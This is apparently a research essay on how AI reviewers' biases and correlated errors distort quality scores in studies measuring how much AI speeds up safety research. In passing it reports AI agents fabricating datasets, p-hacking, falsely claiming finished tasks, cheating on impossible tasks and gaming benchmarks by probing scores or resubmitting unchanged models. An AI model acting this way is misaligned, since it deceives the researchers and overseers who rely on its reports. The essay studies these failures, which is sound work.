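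The models' explanations show how an error can persuade a reviewer. One model flagged that the captions in a flawed proposal leaked information the method should not have had, but still preferred that proposal because the leak was "explicitly disclosed" and the other version left the procedure unspecified. Another model favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in the field. A third criticised a proposal for leaving certain failures out of a success rate, then praised the same choice when the order of the proposals was reversed.

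The model described the leak correctly but counted this flaw in the proposal's favour. This kind of error could matter a lot for AI-assisted work if AI help makes it easier to write detailed, conventional descriptions of a method, whether or not the method is right.

### Reading the code as well as the paper

Some errors leave no trace in the text. If researchers run an experiment with ten random seeds and report the best three as if they were the only ones, the paper can still be internally consistent. A reviewer that reads only the paper can't discover the missing runs, however capable it is.

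Systems that automate research make errors of this kind. Shah, Ziming Luo and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and a later version of The AI Scientist. Both made up datasets and reported the results as if they came from the original ones. Both also p-hacked, trying several analyses and reporting one that looked good. The AI Scientist also chose easier benchmarks. In the slides from NeurIPS, Shah recommends requiring anyone who submits a paper from such a system to include its code and full logs, and having language models check them.

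This is sensible advice, but we have little evidence of how much it helps to give reviewers access to code. The AAAI-26 system, which could run code, caught more planted errors than a single prompt did, but it had other advantages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the code. A better test would give the same model the same flawed papers with and without the code and change nothing else.

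A reviewer with access to the code would still miss some persuasive errors. It could find the two templates if it thought to check how the prompts were made, but it couldn't tell from the code whether a detector that works on a small model would work on a much larger one. Access could also affect the assisted and unassisted arms differently. AI agents often log everything they do, while a person working alone may keep only the final script, so a reviewer that reads logs would have more chances to find faults in the assisted arm.

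### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may miss more errors in AI-written safety research than in human work. The planted-error studies don't test this directly, because they mostly put artificial errors into human-written papers. Some of the reasons also apply differently when the reviewer is a model.

*Optimisation pressure* is the most important of the five for a speedup study. Developers train models on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct. On a hard-to-supervise task, a convincing mistake gets the same reward as a right answer, so the mistakes that remain after training should be the ones that people don't notice.

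There is good evidence that models misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29% of samples. But the testers caught this behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The examples don't show that training makes errors harder to spot, so that claim remains a conjecture.

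The same pressure can act on AI reviewers, both when developers use models to grade other models in training and when a researcher asks a model to check a draft. Suppose two write-ups each contain five equally serious errors, but one researcher has already run the reviewing model over the draft and fixed everything it found. Experts who found every error would rate the two equally, but the model would find none of the errors in the checked write-up and might find three in the other. People can also fool AI reviewers deliberately, as Ananya (2026) describes in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

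Models may also make *alien mistakes*, which don't resemble human ones. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it. The example is plausible, but it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. An AI reviewer won't see the file name if it reads only the paper. If it also reads the code, it might be better than a person at recognising such mistakes, or it might, like the agent, see nothing wrong with the name.

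*Correlated research* is a problem because copies of one model share their training and may make the same mistakes. Ten papers that rest on the same false assumption are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about people combining many papers into one judgement about whether a system is safe. In a speedup study, the danger is that the assisted write-ups share an assumption that the AI reviewer also fails to flag, an error that adding more write-ups would not correct.

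*Research volume* is mostly a problem for human reviewers, because AI reviewers don't get tired or rushed. AI can produce more work than people have time to check, and people miss errors when they hurry. Sankaran and Banerjee's research sprint is consistent with this concern.

The last reason is *arguments that humans cannot evaluate*. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that future safety research, on AI systems far more capable than people, may depend on concepts that people can't follow. An AI reviewer might follow them, but no human expert could check its score.

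## What several AI reviewers add to one

If errors average out, as premise 3 assumes, a speedup study can get more accurate quality scores by collecting more reviews, for example by having one model score every write-up ten times or by using several models. Extra reviews are cheap, since the 23,652 behind *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost about 5.8 cents each at list prices, but averaging removes only some kinds of error.

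Suppose that experts would give the write-up about the lie detector a 4 because of its two prompt templates. An AI reviewer's score could differ from this because of:

- *variation between runs*: the same model may give the write-up a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next
- *differences between models*: one model is stricter than another, or cares more about statistics
- *shared errors*: no model notices the problem with the templates

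Suppose a paper deserves a 4, but every model misses the same problem, which adds 2 points to each score. A strict model then takes off 1 point and a generous one adds 1, so over many runs they average 5 and 7. The average of the two is 6, which is still 2 points too high. More runs and more models would make that average more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

### How much one model varies

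In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study in which models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the percentage was in the low 30s.

Voss's view that this is a failure at the most basic task of reviewing seems too harsh. Even a model that gave its usual score 95% of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 60% of papers (0.95¹⁰). Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

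Small variations in a reviewer's scores matter when a study compares two versions of the same work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), three scores that the same model gave the same project differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the score changes after the third round of work were smaller than the grader's own variation, so a single review often wasn't enough to tell whether a revision had helped.

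A model can also grade individual rubric items consistently but give inconsistent overall grades. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, had two models each grade every submission four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on rubric items, but it gave the same overall grade all four times for only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's inconsistencies more often affected the items that decided whether a submission passed.

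A reviewer can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every paper a 5. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an old model, rate 11,513 papers three times from their abstracts. The runs had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with each other, and their averaged scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the ground truth. If the variation between runs is independent, these figures imply that even an unlimited number of runs would raise the 0.20 to only about 0.26. The remaining error comes from the model and its instructions, so it recurs in every run.

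### The effective number of reviewers

Adding different models helps more, but how much depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose that *k* reviewers score the same write-up, that their errors are equally large, and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has this variance:

variance for one reviewer × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With independent errors, the average of *n* reviewers would have a variance of one reviewer's divided by *n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

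effective number of reviewers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent reviewers. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, here about 1.7, but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
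| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Correlation is unaffected by any error that is the same for every write-up. A panel could therefore have a high effective number of reviewers and still score every write-up, or every write-up in one arm, two points too high.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

A correlation of 0.6 is a plausible assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is a judgement of quality on a scale. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

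This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating appears in both models' "errors". If two models and a human all made independent errors of the same size, the models' differences from the human rating would still have a correlation of 0.5. A speedup study that used one expert's scores to estimate *r* would have the same problem.

Multiple-choice questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure how often models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using better models therefore won't necessarily make the reviewers on a panel more independent.

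*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ 4.1). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Kohli calculates that this would have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

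Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but a more recent test of legal knowledge found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

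### How alike AI reviews are

Reviews of research are harder to compare than multiple-choice answers. Baumann and colleagues measured their similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. On 60 ICLR papers, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more alike than human ones. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers, which should have little in common, were 37.4% more alike than human ones, and Claude's were 17.6% more alike. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

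Part of this similarity is only repeated phrasing. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) therefore used a model to extract the individual problems from real reviews and match them across reviews. At ICLR, the overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Over those two years, pairs that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. When a model rewrote human reviews without changing their substance, the overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so style explains little of this gap.

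But most of what an extra reviewer writes is still new. In 2027, a third ICLR review listed 7.3 problems on average, 5.5 of which appeared in neither of the other two reviews. In 2026, 6.1 were new. A panel may be more useful for collecting criticisms than for producing a better average score.

The scores that Baumann and colleagues collected give a rough estimate of *r* for research papers. Scores from two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, but AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. In the 2022 ICLR data discussed earlier, scores from two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14. If AI reviewers agreed only about the things that human reviewers agree on, their correlation should be about 0.15² ÷ 0.14, or 0.16. Removing that part leaves an error correlation of about (0.49 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or 0.4, which is close to Kohli's figure. A panel of any size would then be worth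 at most 2.5 independent AI reviewers.

This estimate combines small samples from different years and uses human consensus as the ground truth. Some of what the models share may be good judgement that human reviewers lack.

### Why strict and generous models share blind spots

Models that give very different scores can still make the same mistakes. Suppose a generous model gives three write-ups 7, 8 and 9, and a strict one gives them 3, 4 and 5. If the third write-up is the one with the template problem, both have made the same mistake by ranking it first. The three reviewers at Agents4Science were somewhat like this, with average scores up to two points apart but moderately similar rankings.

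In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested twenty models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, before the conference had made its decisions. Two versions of one model, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, ranked 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the share that Opus 5.5 rated worth accepting was 44 percentage points lower. Opus 5.5 rejected 25 papers that Opus 4.6 had rated worth accepting, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

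Part of the added strictness came from longer reviews. After the reviews were rewritten in a neutral format, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. A model that adds 15 weaknesses to every review will seem much stricter, but it may be no better at noticing a missing control experiment.

A model's strictness depends on how its developer trained it to respond and on the wording of the prompt, both of which can change quickly. Its criteria for good research come from the papers and textbooks in its training data, which are probably much the same for every large model. This overlap would explain why models from different companies share blind spots, although none of these studies tests that explanation directly.

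Models also share blind spots about a paper's merits. Guo had four leading models review papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. Of the 12 papers that all four reviewed, six got a rating below the acceptance threshold from every model. Strictness explains some of this, since GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly every paper a 2 out of 4. But when asked for a percentile, both GPT models ranked the award winners barely higher than ordinary submissions. Opus 5.5 gave the winners a median of 51, against 45 for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon distinguished them much better, with medians of 77 and 58.

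### When the reviewers read each other's reviews

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested a panel of AI reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, in a study submitted on 3 December 2026 and described in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The panel included models from eight families, among them Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. Its average agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the average of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

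This is a good result for premise 1, at least on machine-learning papers, because many speedup studies could not afford three experts per write-up. Guo's results also favor premise 1. Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human on the same 99 papers, although the difference could just about be due to chance.

The panel's eight reviews together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. However, human reviewers also miss most of each other's points, and this measure did not count problems that only the models had raised.

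When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. This is a reason not to let AI reviewers discuss their scores, because the added agreement makes the scores look more reliable without reducing their error.

Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs and decide whether to accept each paper. In one case, all nine read the AI-written reviews and recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. Across the study, all nine contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews and on 5.8% when they had human ones.

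The nine models' judgments were far from independent, since they all read the same reviews. If nine models each disagreed with a conference on 40% of papers, independently, all nine would disagree with it on only 0.03%. These nine may have been right about the rejected paper, but their unanimity is little more evidence of that than a single model's opinion of those reviews would be. The comparison also favours human reviews, because the conferences had used those reviews to make their decisions.

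### What mixing model families achieves

Using reviewers from different model families reduces the effect of errors that only one family makes. If a GPT reviewer gives papers written with GPT an undeserved 0.6 points and two reviewers from other families don't, averaging the three scores cuts the bonus to 0.2 points.

Mixing families also makes the panel's other errors less alike, but only a little. In Kohli's study, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the original nine-model panel was, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

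Combining two models with low agreement does not always produce better reviews than using one. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the rank correlations between six models' ratings of 150 papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. A model may disagree with the others because it notices different things or because its scores are close to random, and averaging random scores with a good reviewer's scores makes the result less accurate. The formula for the effective number of reviewers assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate. When they are not, as in the Colombian law test, the best model alone can beat the panel.

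A study that uses several models should have each one score every write-up in both arms. Otherwise, a difference in strictness between models could look like a difference between the arms. The same applies to versions of a model. If Opus 4.6 had scored one arm in the spring and Opus 5.5 the other in the autumn, the second arm would have looked much worse even if its write-ups were just as good. Researchers should also put the models' scores on a common scale before averaging them, so that a model with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the average.

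Disagreement within the panel can help researchers decide which write-ups experts should read. Experts should also read some of the write-ups on which the panel agrees, since errors shared by all the reviewers go unnoticed there. Adding more than a few models helps little. With an error correlation of 0.4, three reviewers are worth 1.7 independent ones and ten are worth 2.2.

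## How reviewer bias changes a measured speedup

Using several AI reviewers averages out some errors, but not those that favour one arm of a study. Such a bias can hide or reverse a real difference between the arms, and it distorts the result more in some study designs than in others.

### From scores to a measured difference

Suppose that an AI reviewer scores every write-up, and that its scores follow a simple rule:

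AI score = c + λ × true quality + δ × assisted + noise

*Assisted* is 1 if the researcher had AI help and 0 if not. The constant c is the reviewer's general leniency or strictness. λ (lambda) is the number of points the score rises when true quality rises by one point, so a reviewer that keeps its scores close to the middle of the scale has a λ below 1. δ (delta) is the differential bias, whether it comes from a preference for model-written prose or from a kind of mistake that the reviewer misses and that is more common in assisted work. The noise averages zero in each arm.

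The average score is then c + λ × average quality + δ in the assisted arm, and c + λ × average quality in the unassisted arm. Subtracting the second from the first removes c. If τ (tau) is the true difference in average quality, assisted minus unassisted, this leaves:

measured difference = λτ + δ

A low λ makes the true difference look smaller without changing its sign, but a large enough δ can reverse the sign. If the human panel in the study by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues was right to rate both arms equally, the true difference τ was zero, and the extra 0.13 points GPT-4.1 gave the assisted proposals were entirely bias.

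Now suppose that λ is 1 and AI help makes the write-ups 0.3 points worse, but the reviewer gives them a bonus of 0.45 points. Rewriting raised scores by that much in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, though some of the increase may have been deserved. The measured difference is −0.3 + 0.45 = +0.15, so AI help seems to have improved the work.

A larger study doesn't fix this. If the scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2 ÷ n), where n is the number of write-ups per arm:

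| Write-ups per arm | Measured difference | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.15 | 0.12 | −0.09 to +0.39 |
| 2,000 | +0.15 | 0.04 | +0.08 to +0.22 |

Readers of the smaller study would at least see that the result could be due to chance, but the larger study looks like strong evidence that AI helped. The true value of −0.3 is outside both confidence intervals because they account for random error but not for reviewer bias.

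A study of how often the reviewer's verdicts match those of experts could easily miss the bias, even though the bias reverses the result of the speedup study. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each arm, the reviewer's scores in this example have a correlation of 0.81 with true quality, compared with 0.84 without the bias.

The same thing can happen when a reviewer only passes or fails each piece of work. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a language model that judges the old and new versions of an AI product. The judge passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones, which gives a λ of 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. The new version's outputs are good 65% of the time, 2 percentage points more often than the old version's. But suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good outputs. Then δ is −0.03 × 65, or −1.95 points, and the measured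 difference is 0.85 × 2 − 1.95 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline even though the judge is almost equally accurate on both versions.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a similar case with real data. Two small models' true scores on a set of maths questions differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the raw marks from an AI judge put the better model 4.6 points behind.

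### Why not divide quality by hours?

A speedup study has to combine quality with time, and the obvious way is to divide the quality score by the hours worked. In the earlier example, unassisted researchers scored 7 in 30 hours and assisted researchers scored 5 in 20 hours. That is 0.23 points per hour without AI and 0.25 with it, so AI seems to raise productivity by 7%.

But this figure depends on where the scale starts and how lenient the reviewer is, because it is calculated by dividing scores. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same write-ups would get a 6 and a 4, and both arms would earn 0.20 points per hour. If the reviewer were two points more generous on the original scale, the write-ups would get a 9 and a 7, and the assisted arm would lead by 17%. The difference between the two scores would be two points in both cases.

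Quality points also don't add up the way hours do, since two papers that each deserve a 4 are worth less than one that deserves an 8. If someone hands in hasty notes after half an hour and gets a 2, they have earned 4 points per hour, far more than anyone who did the research properly.

### Equal time or equal quality

It is better to hold either time or score fixed and measure the other. In an *equal-time* design, everyone works for, say, 20 hours, and the study compares the scores. The result is λτ + δ, as above, measured in points, so it shows whether AI help improved the work but not how many hours it saved.

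In an *equal-quality* design, everyone works until their write-up reaches a set score, and the study compares the hours. This measures a speedup directly, but a biased reviewer effectively sets a lower bar for the assisted arm. Assisted work passes when its true quality is still δ ÷ λ points below what unassisted work needs. If assisted researchers take h hours to improve their work by one point near the bar, then:

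apparent hours = true hours − h × δ ÷ λ

In the earlier example, assisted researchers needed 12 more hours to get from a 5 to a 7, for a total of 32. The unassisted researchers needed 30, so AI slowed the work down slightly. At 6 hours per point, a bias of 0.45 points takes 2.7 hours off the assisted total, and the slowdown becomes a small speedup. The distortion grows if the last improvements are harder to make:

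| Hours to gain one point near the bar | Apparent hours with AI | Apparent speedup (true value 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 26.6 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 23.0 | 1.30 |

A reviewer bias of a given number of points can be trivial or serious, depending on how fast the work is still improving. The same problem arises when researchers convert the result of an equal-time study into hours.

Noise matters too if participants can submit drafts until one passes. Suppose a draft's true quality is below the bar, so it passes 16% of the time. Someone who submits it unchanged five times has a 58% chance of passing at least once. AI help makes it easier to produce new drafts, so the assisted arm would probably get more of these lucky passes.

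A study can get around this by saving every participant's draft at fixed times and scoring the drafts after the study ends. The same scores show which arm was ahead at each time and when each arm reached a given quality. Comparing scores at equal times is the safer main result because the bias stays the same size in points, whereas converting to hours multiplies it by a rate, in hours per point, that the study also has to estimate.

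### Comparing safety with capabilities research

A bias that affects only safety research or only capabilities research can make safety research seem to keep up when it is falling behind.

Suppose a typical project in either field takes 30 hours without AI. With AI, a capabilities project of the same quality takes 20 hours and a safety project takes 25, so the true speedups are 1.5 and 1.2. A benchmark scores the capabilities work without bias. An AI reviewer overrates the safety work by δ = 0.45 points, and each point corresponds to 12 hours of work. The safety project then seems to take 25 − 5.4 = 19.6 hours, a speedup of 1.53, and the measured gap between the fields disappears.

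The bias could also have the opposite sign. If AI help filled safety papers with hedges and the reviewer marked hedging down, a δ of −0.45 would make the safety project seem to take 30.4 hours, and the company would conclude that AI had not helped its safety researchers.

Having the same AI reviewer score both fields might not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research, and a reviewer may be worse at telling good work from bad on them. If AI help improved work in both fields by 0.6 points, but λ was 1 for capabilities papers and 0.5 for safety papers, the measured gains would be 0.6 and 0.3. Safety research would seem to benefit half as much, even if δ was zero in both fields.

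### How Anthropic scored its automated researchers

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research, and in both it relied on benchmarks instead of reviews. The studies compared AI agents with people, rather than people with and without AI, so they weren't strictly speedup studies. But they still had to measure AI and human research on the same scale.

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. As a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.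 The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't imply any particular speedup. The people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own, and the two groups differed in both the time they spent and the quality of their results.

The August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is the one with ten alignment failures mentioned earlier. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

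(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also had to keep the model's general abilities largely intact. For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures. The team implemented their 30 ideas.

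The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, though it resembles one made at equal quality. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. The people also couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones.

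Benchmarks are much less exposed to this bias, because a clearer or more confident write-up earns no points. A smaller risk remains because some of the August benchmarks use a language model to grade the retrained model's answers. A training method could gain points by making those answers sound better to that grader.

Agents can cheat on benchmarks in other ways. In April, some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In August, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. An equal-quality design with unlimited submissions is vulnerable to the same tactic.

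A good benchmark score may not carry over to other settings. The best method from April scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, two kinds of data the agents had not used to develop it. The team found no significant improvement when it tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems.

The main loss is in research that benchmarks can't score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the April study, explains that the team deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not so neat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their agents couldn't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and the study doesn't measure how well anyone chooses which failures to work on.

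A speedup measured only on tasks with benchmarks will be too high for safety research as a whole if AI helps less with other tasks. Suppose tasks with benchmarks take up 40% of a project's hours, and AI makes them ten times as fast but does nothing for the other 60%. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, an overall speedup of less than 1.6 times.

### Trials that used AI graders

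There seems to be no published speedup study of safety research that relies on AI reviewers for its quality scores. Studies of other research often use cruder measures. For example, *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, a 2026 case study on climate research, asked 13 scientists to estimate how many hours their contribution would have taken without AI. *AISSISTANT* (2025) reports that a writing task took five expert users 34 minutes with its system and 99 minutes by hand, which is a speedup of 2.9 if the results were equally good.

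AI graders are already in use outside safety research. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared essays written under set time limits by people with and without access to a language model. A language model graded the essays, mainly by identifying which arguments from a fixed list each one contained. This probably leaves less room for style bias than a general rating does, but few research projects have a list of right answers.

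The most informative example is *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a workplace trial that tested different ways of using AI with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. In one task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a plan. One group worked however they liked, and the other followed a set procedure for using the AI together. Both groups had Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, graded each plan three times on a 22-point scale, and the study used the median score. Pairs who followed the procedure scored 5.0 points lower.

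Eight trained people also graded 96 documents, 48 from this task and 48 from a second one, without knowing the arm or the AI's score. The AI's scores were 4.9 points higher than theirs on average, and the gap was about the same in both arms. Farach and colleagues conclude that the bias did not distort the comparison. That goes a little too far, because 48 documents per task are too few to rule out a small distortion. If the gap between the AI and human scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the check could miss a 2-point difference in bias between the arms. A bias of that size wouldn't fully explain the 5-point difference, but it would hide the smaller effects that a speedup study may be looking for.

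The AI also seemed to favor longer plans. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with word count, and the pairs who followed the procedure wrote much shorter plans (454 words versus 740). Adjusting for length reduced the difference from 5.0 to 3.3 points. The adjusted figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since a longer plan may contain more good ideas.

Leniency does matter when it pushes many scores to the maximum, as in the second task. The AI gave 68% of the documents the full 20 points, while the average human score was 11.8. Once most documents have full marks, better work can't score higher, so λ falls towards zero.

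The trial also scored drafts saved at 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Of the pairs who followed the procedure, 34% reached 70% of the maximum score, compared with 69% of the other pairs. Among the pairs that reached that score, both groups took about the same number of drafts. Comparing times only for those pairs would have hidden the difference in how many reached it.

Because everyone in this trial had AI help, a general preference among reviewers for AI prose would have raised scores in both arms. In a study that compares people with and without AI, it would raise only the AI group's scores.

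### Reducing the bias

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a biased judge as one whose average score changes when a rewrite alters only the surface of a text and keeps its facts and logic. This suggests a remedy in which one model rewrites every write-up from both arms in the same style, and the AI reviewer scores only the rewritten versions. Scoring the originals as well would show how much the prose had affected the scores. If rewriting raised the unassisted arm's score by 0.5 points and the assisted arm's by 0.1, about 0.4 points of the original gap came from the writing.

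Rewriting the drafts would probably remove most of the bias that comes from wording, but not the bias that comes from content, because a faithful rewrite keeps the needless qualifications, the long appendix and any error that the reviewer misses. The rewriter may also repair a mistake or invent a missing detail, and may have more opportunities to do so in unassisted drafts, so someone would have to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Rewriting also removes real gains in clarity, so it suits only studies designed from the start not to count them.

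Hiding who had AI help takes little effort and is worth doing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing metadata, shuffling the outputs and using graders who have no other role in the study. Blinding matters when the reviewers are human experts too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Majumder and Lee, 2025), a randomised trial, found that how people edited abstracts depended more on whether they thought an AI had written them than on objective quality.

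A model's style can still identify its work after the label is removed. In Anthropic's April study, agents worked out how to group unlabelled code from several models by the model that wrote it. Hiding authorship is therefore more useful when the work is also rewritten.

Choosing an AI reviewer from a different model family helps less, since it removes only self-preference, and it may be impossible if participants can use any model they like. A second reviewer from the same family is an even weaker check. Farach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but two related models can agree this closely and still share a bias.

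Since some bias may remain after these steps, a speedup study should also report how large δ would have to be to erase its result. In an equal-time study, that is the measured difference. A bias one third the size of the bonus that rewriting earned from the reviewers tested by Baumann and colleagues would erase a 0.15-point lead for the assisted arm, while erasing a 1.35-point lead would take a bias three times the size of that bonus. In an equal-quality study that finds a saving of 10 hours, at 6 hours per point and a λ of 1, the bias would have to be about 1.7 points. Measuring the actual bias requires experts to score some write-ups from both arms.

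## Correcting AI scores with a small expert sample

Researchers can remove an AI reviewer's bias from a speedup study by having experts score a random sample of write-ups from each arm. They then correct the AI's average score for each arm by the average difference between the expert and AI scores in that arm's sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named this method and showed that it works without any assumptions about the model making the predictions. Survey statisticians had long used the same calculation for averages under another name.

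### How the correction works

The AI reviewer scores every write-up in an arm. Experts then score a random sample of them without seeing the AI's scores, and the researchers calculate:

corrected average = average AI score of all write-ups + average of (expert score − AI score) in the expert sample

Take the earlier example in which AI help made the write-ups 0.3 points worse but the reviewer gave them a bonus of 0.45 points. Suppose the reviewer is also half a point too generous to everyone:

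| | Assisted arm | Unassisted arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI score, all write-ups | 6.15 | 6.00 | +0.15 |
| Average expert score minus AI score, expert sample | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Corrected average | 5.20 | 5.50 | −0.30 |

The correction works because the expert sample is random. Apart from chance, the AI's average score in the sample should equal its average in the whole arm, so the two averages cancel and leave the experts' average. This holds even if the AI's scores were too high, too bunched or biased towards one arm. If participants chose which write-ups the experts read, the two averages would no longer cancel.

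The correction does not remove the experts' own errors. If they mark down AI prose by 0.2 points, or overlook the lie detector's two prompt templates, the corrected averages will contain the same mistake.

Each arm needs its own expert sample. A single correction for both arms would add the same number to each average and leave the false lead of 0.15 points in place. Fiedler shows how badly a shared correction can fail, using two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but an AI judge's raw marks put the better model 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge made the same kinds of error on both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Correcting each model separately put it 14.9 points ahead, which was the right order but too large a gap. The judge could hardly tell right answers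 from wrong ones for one of the models, so no correction worked well.

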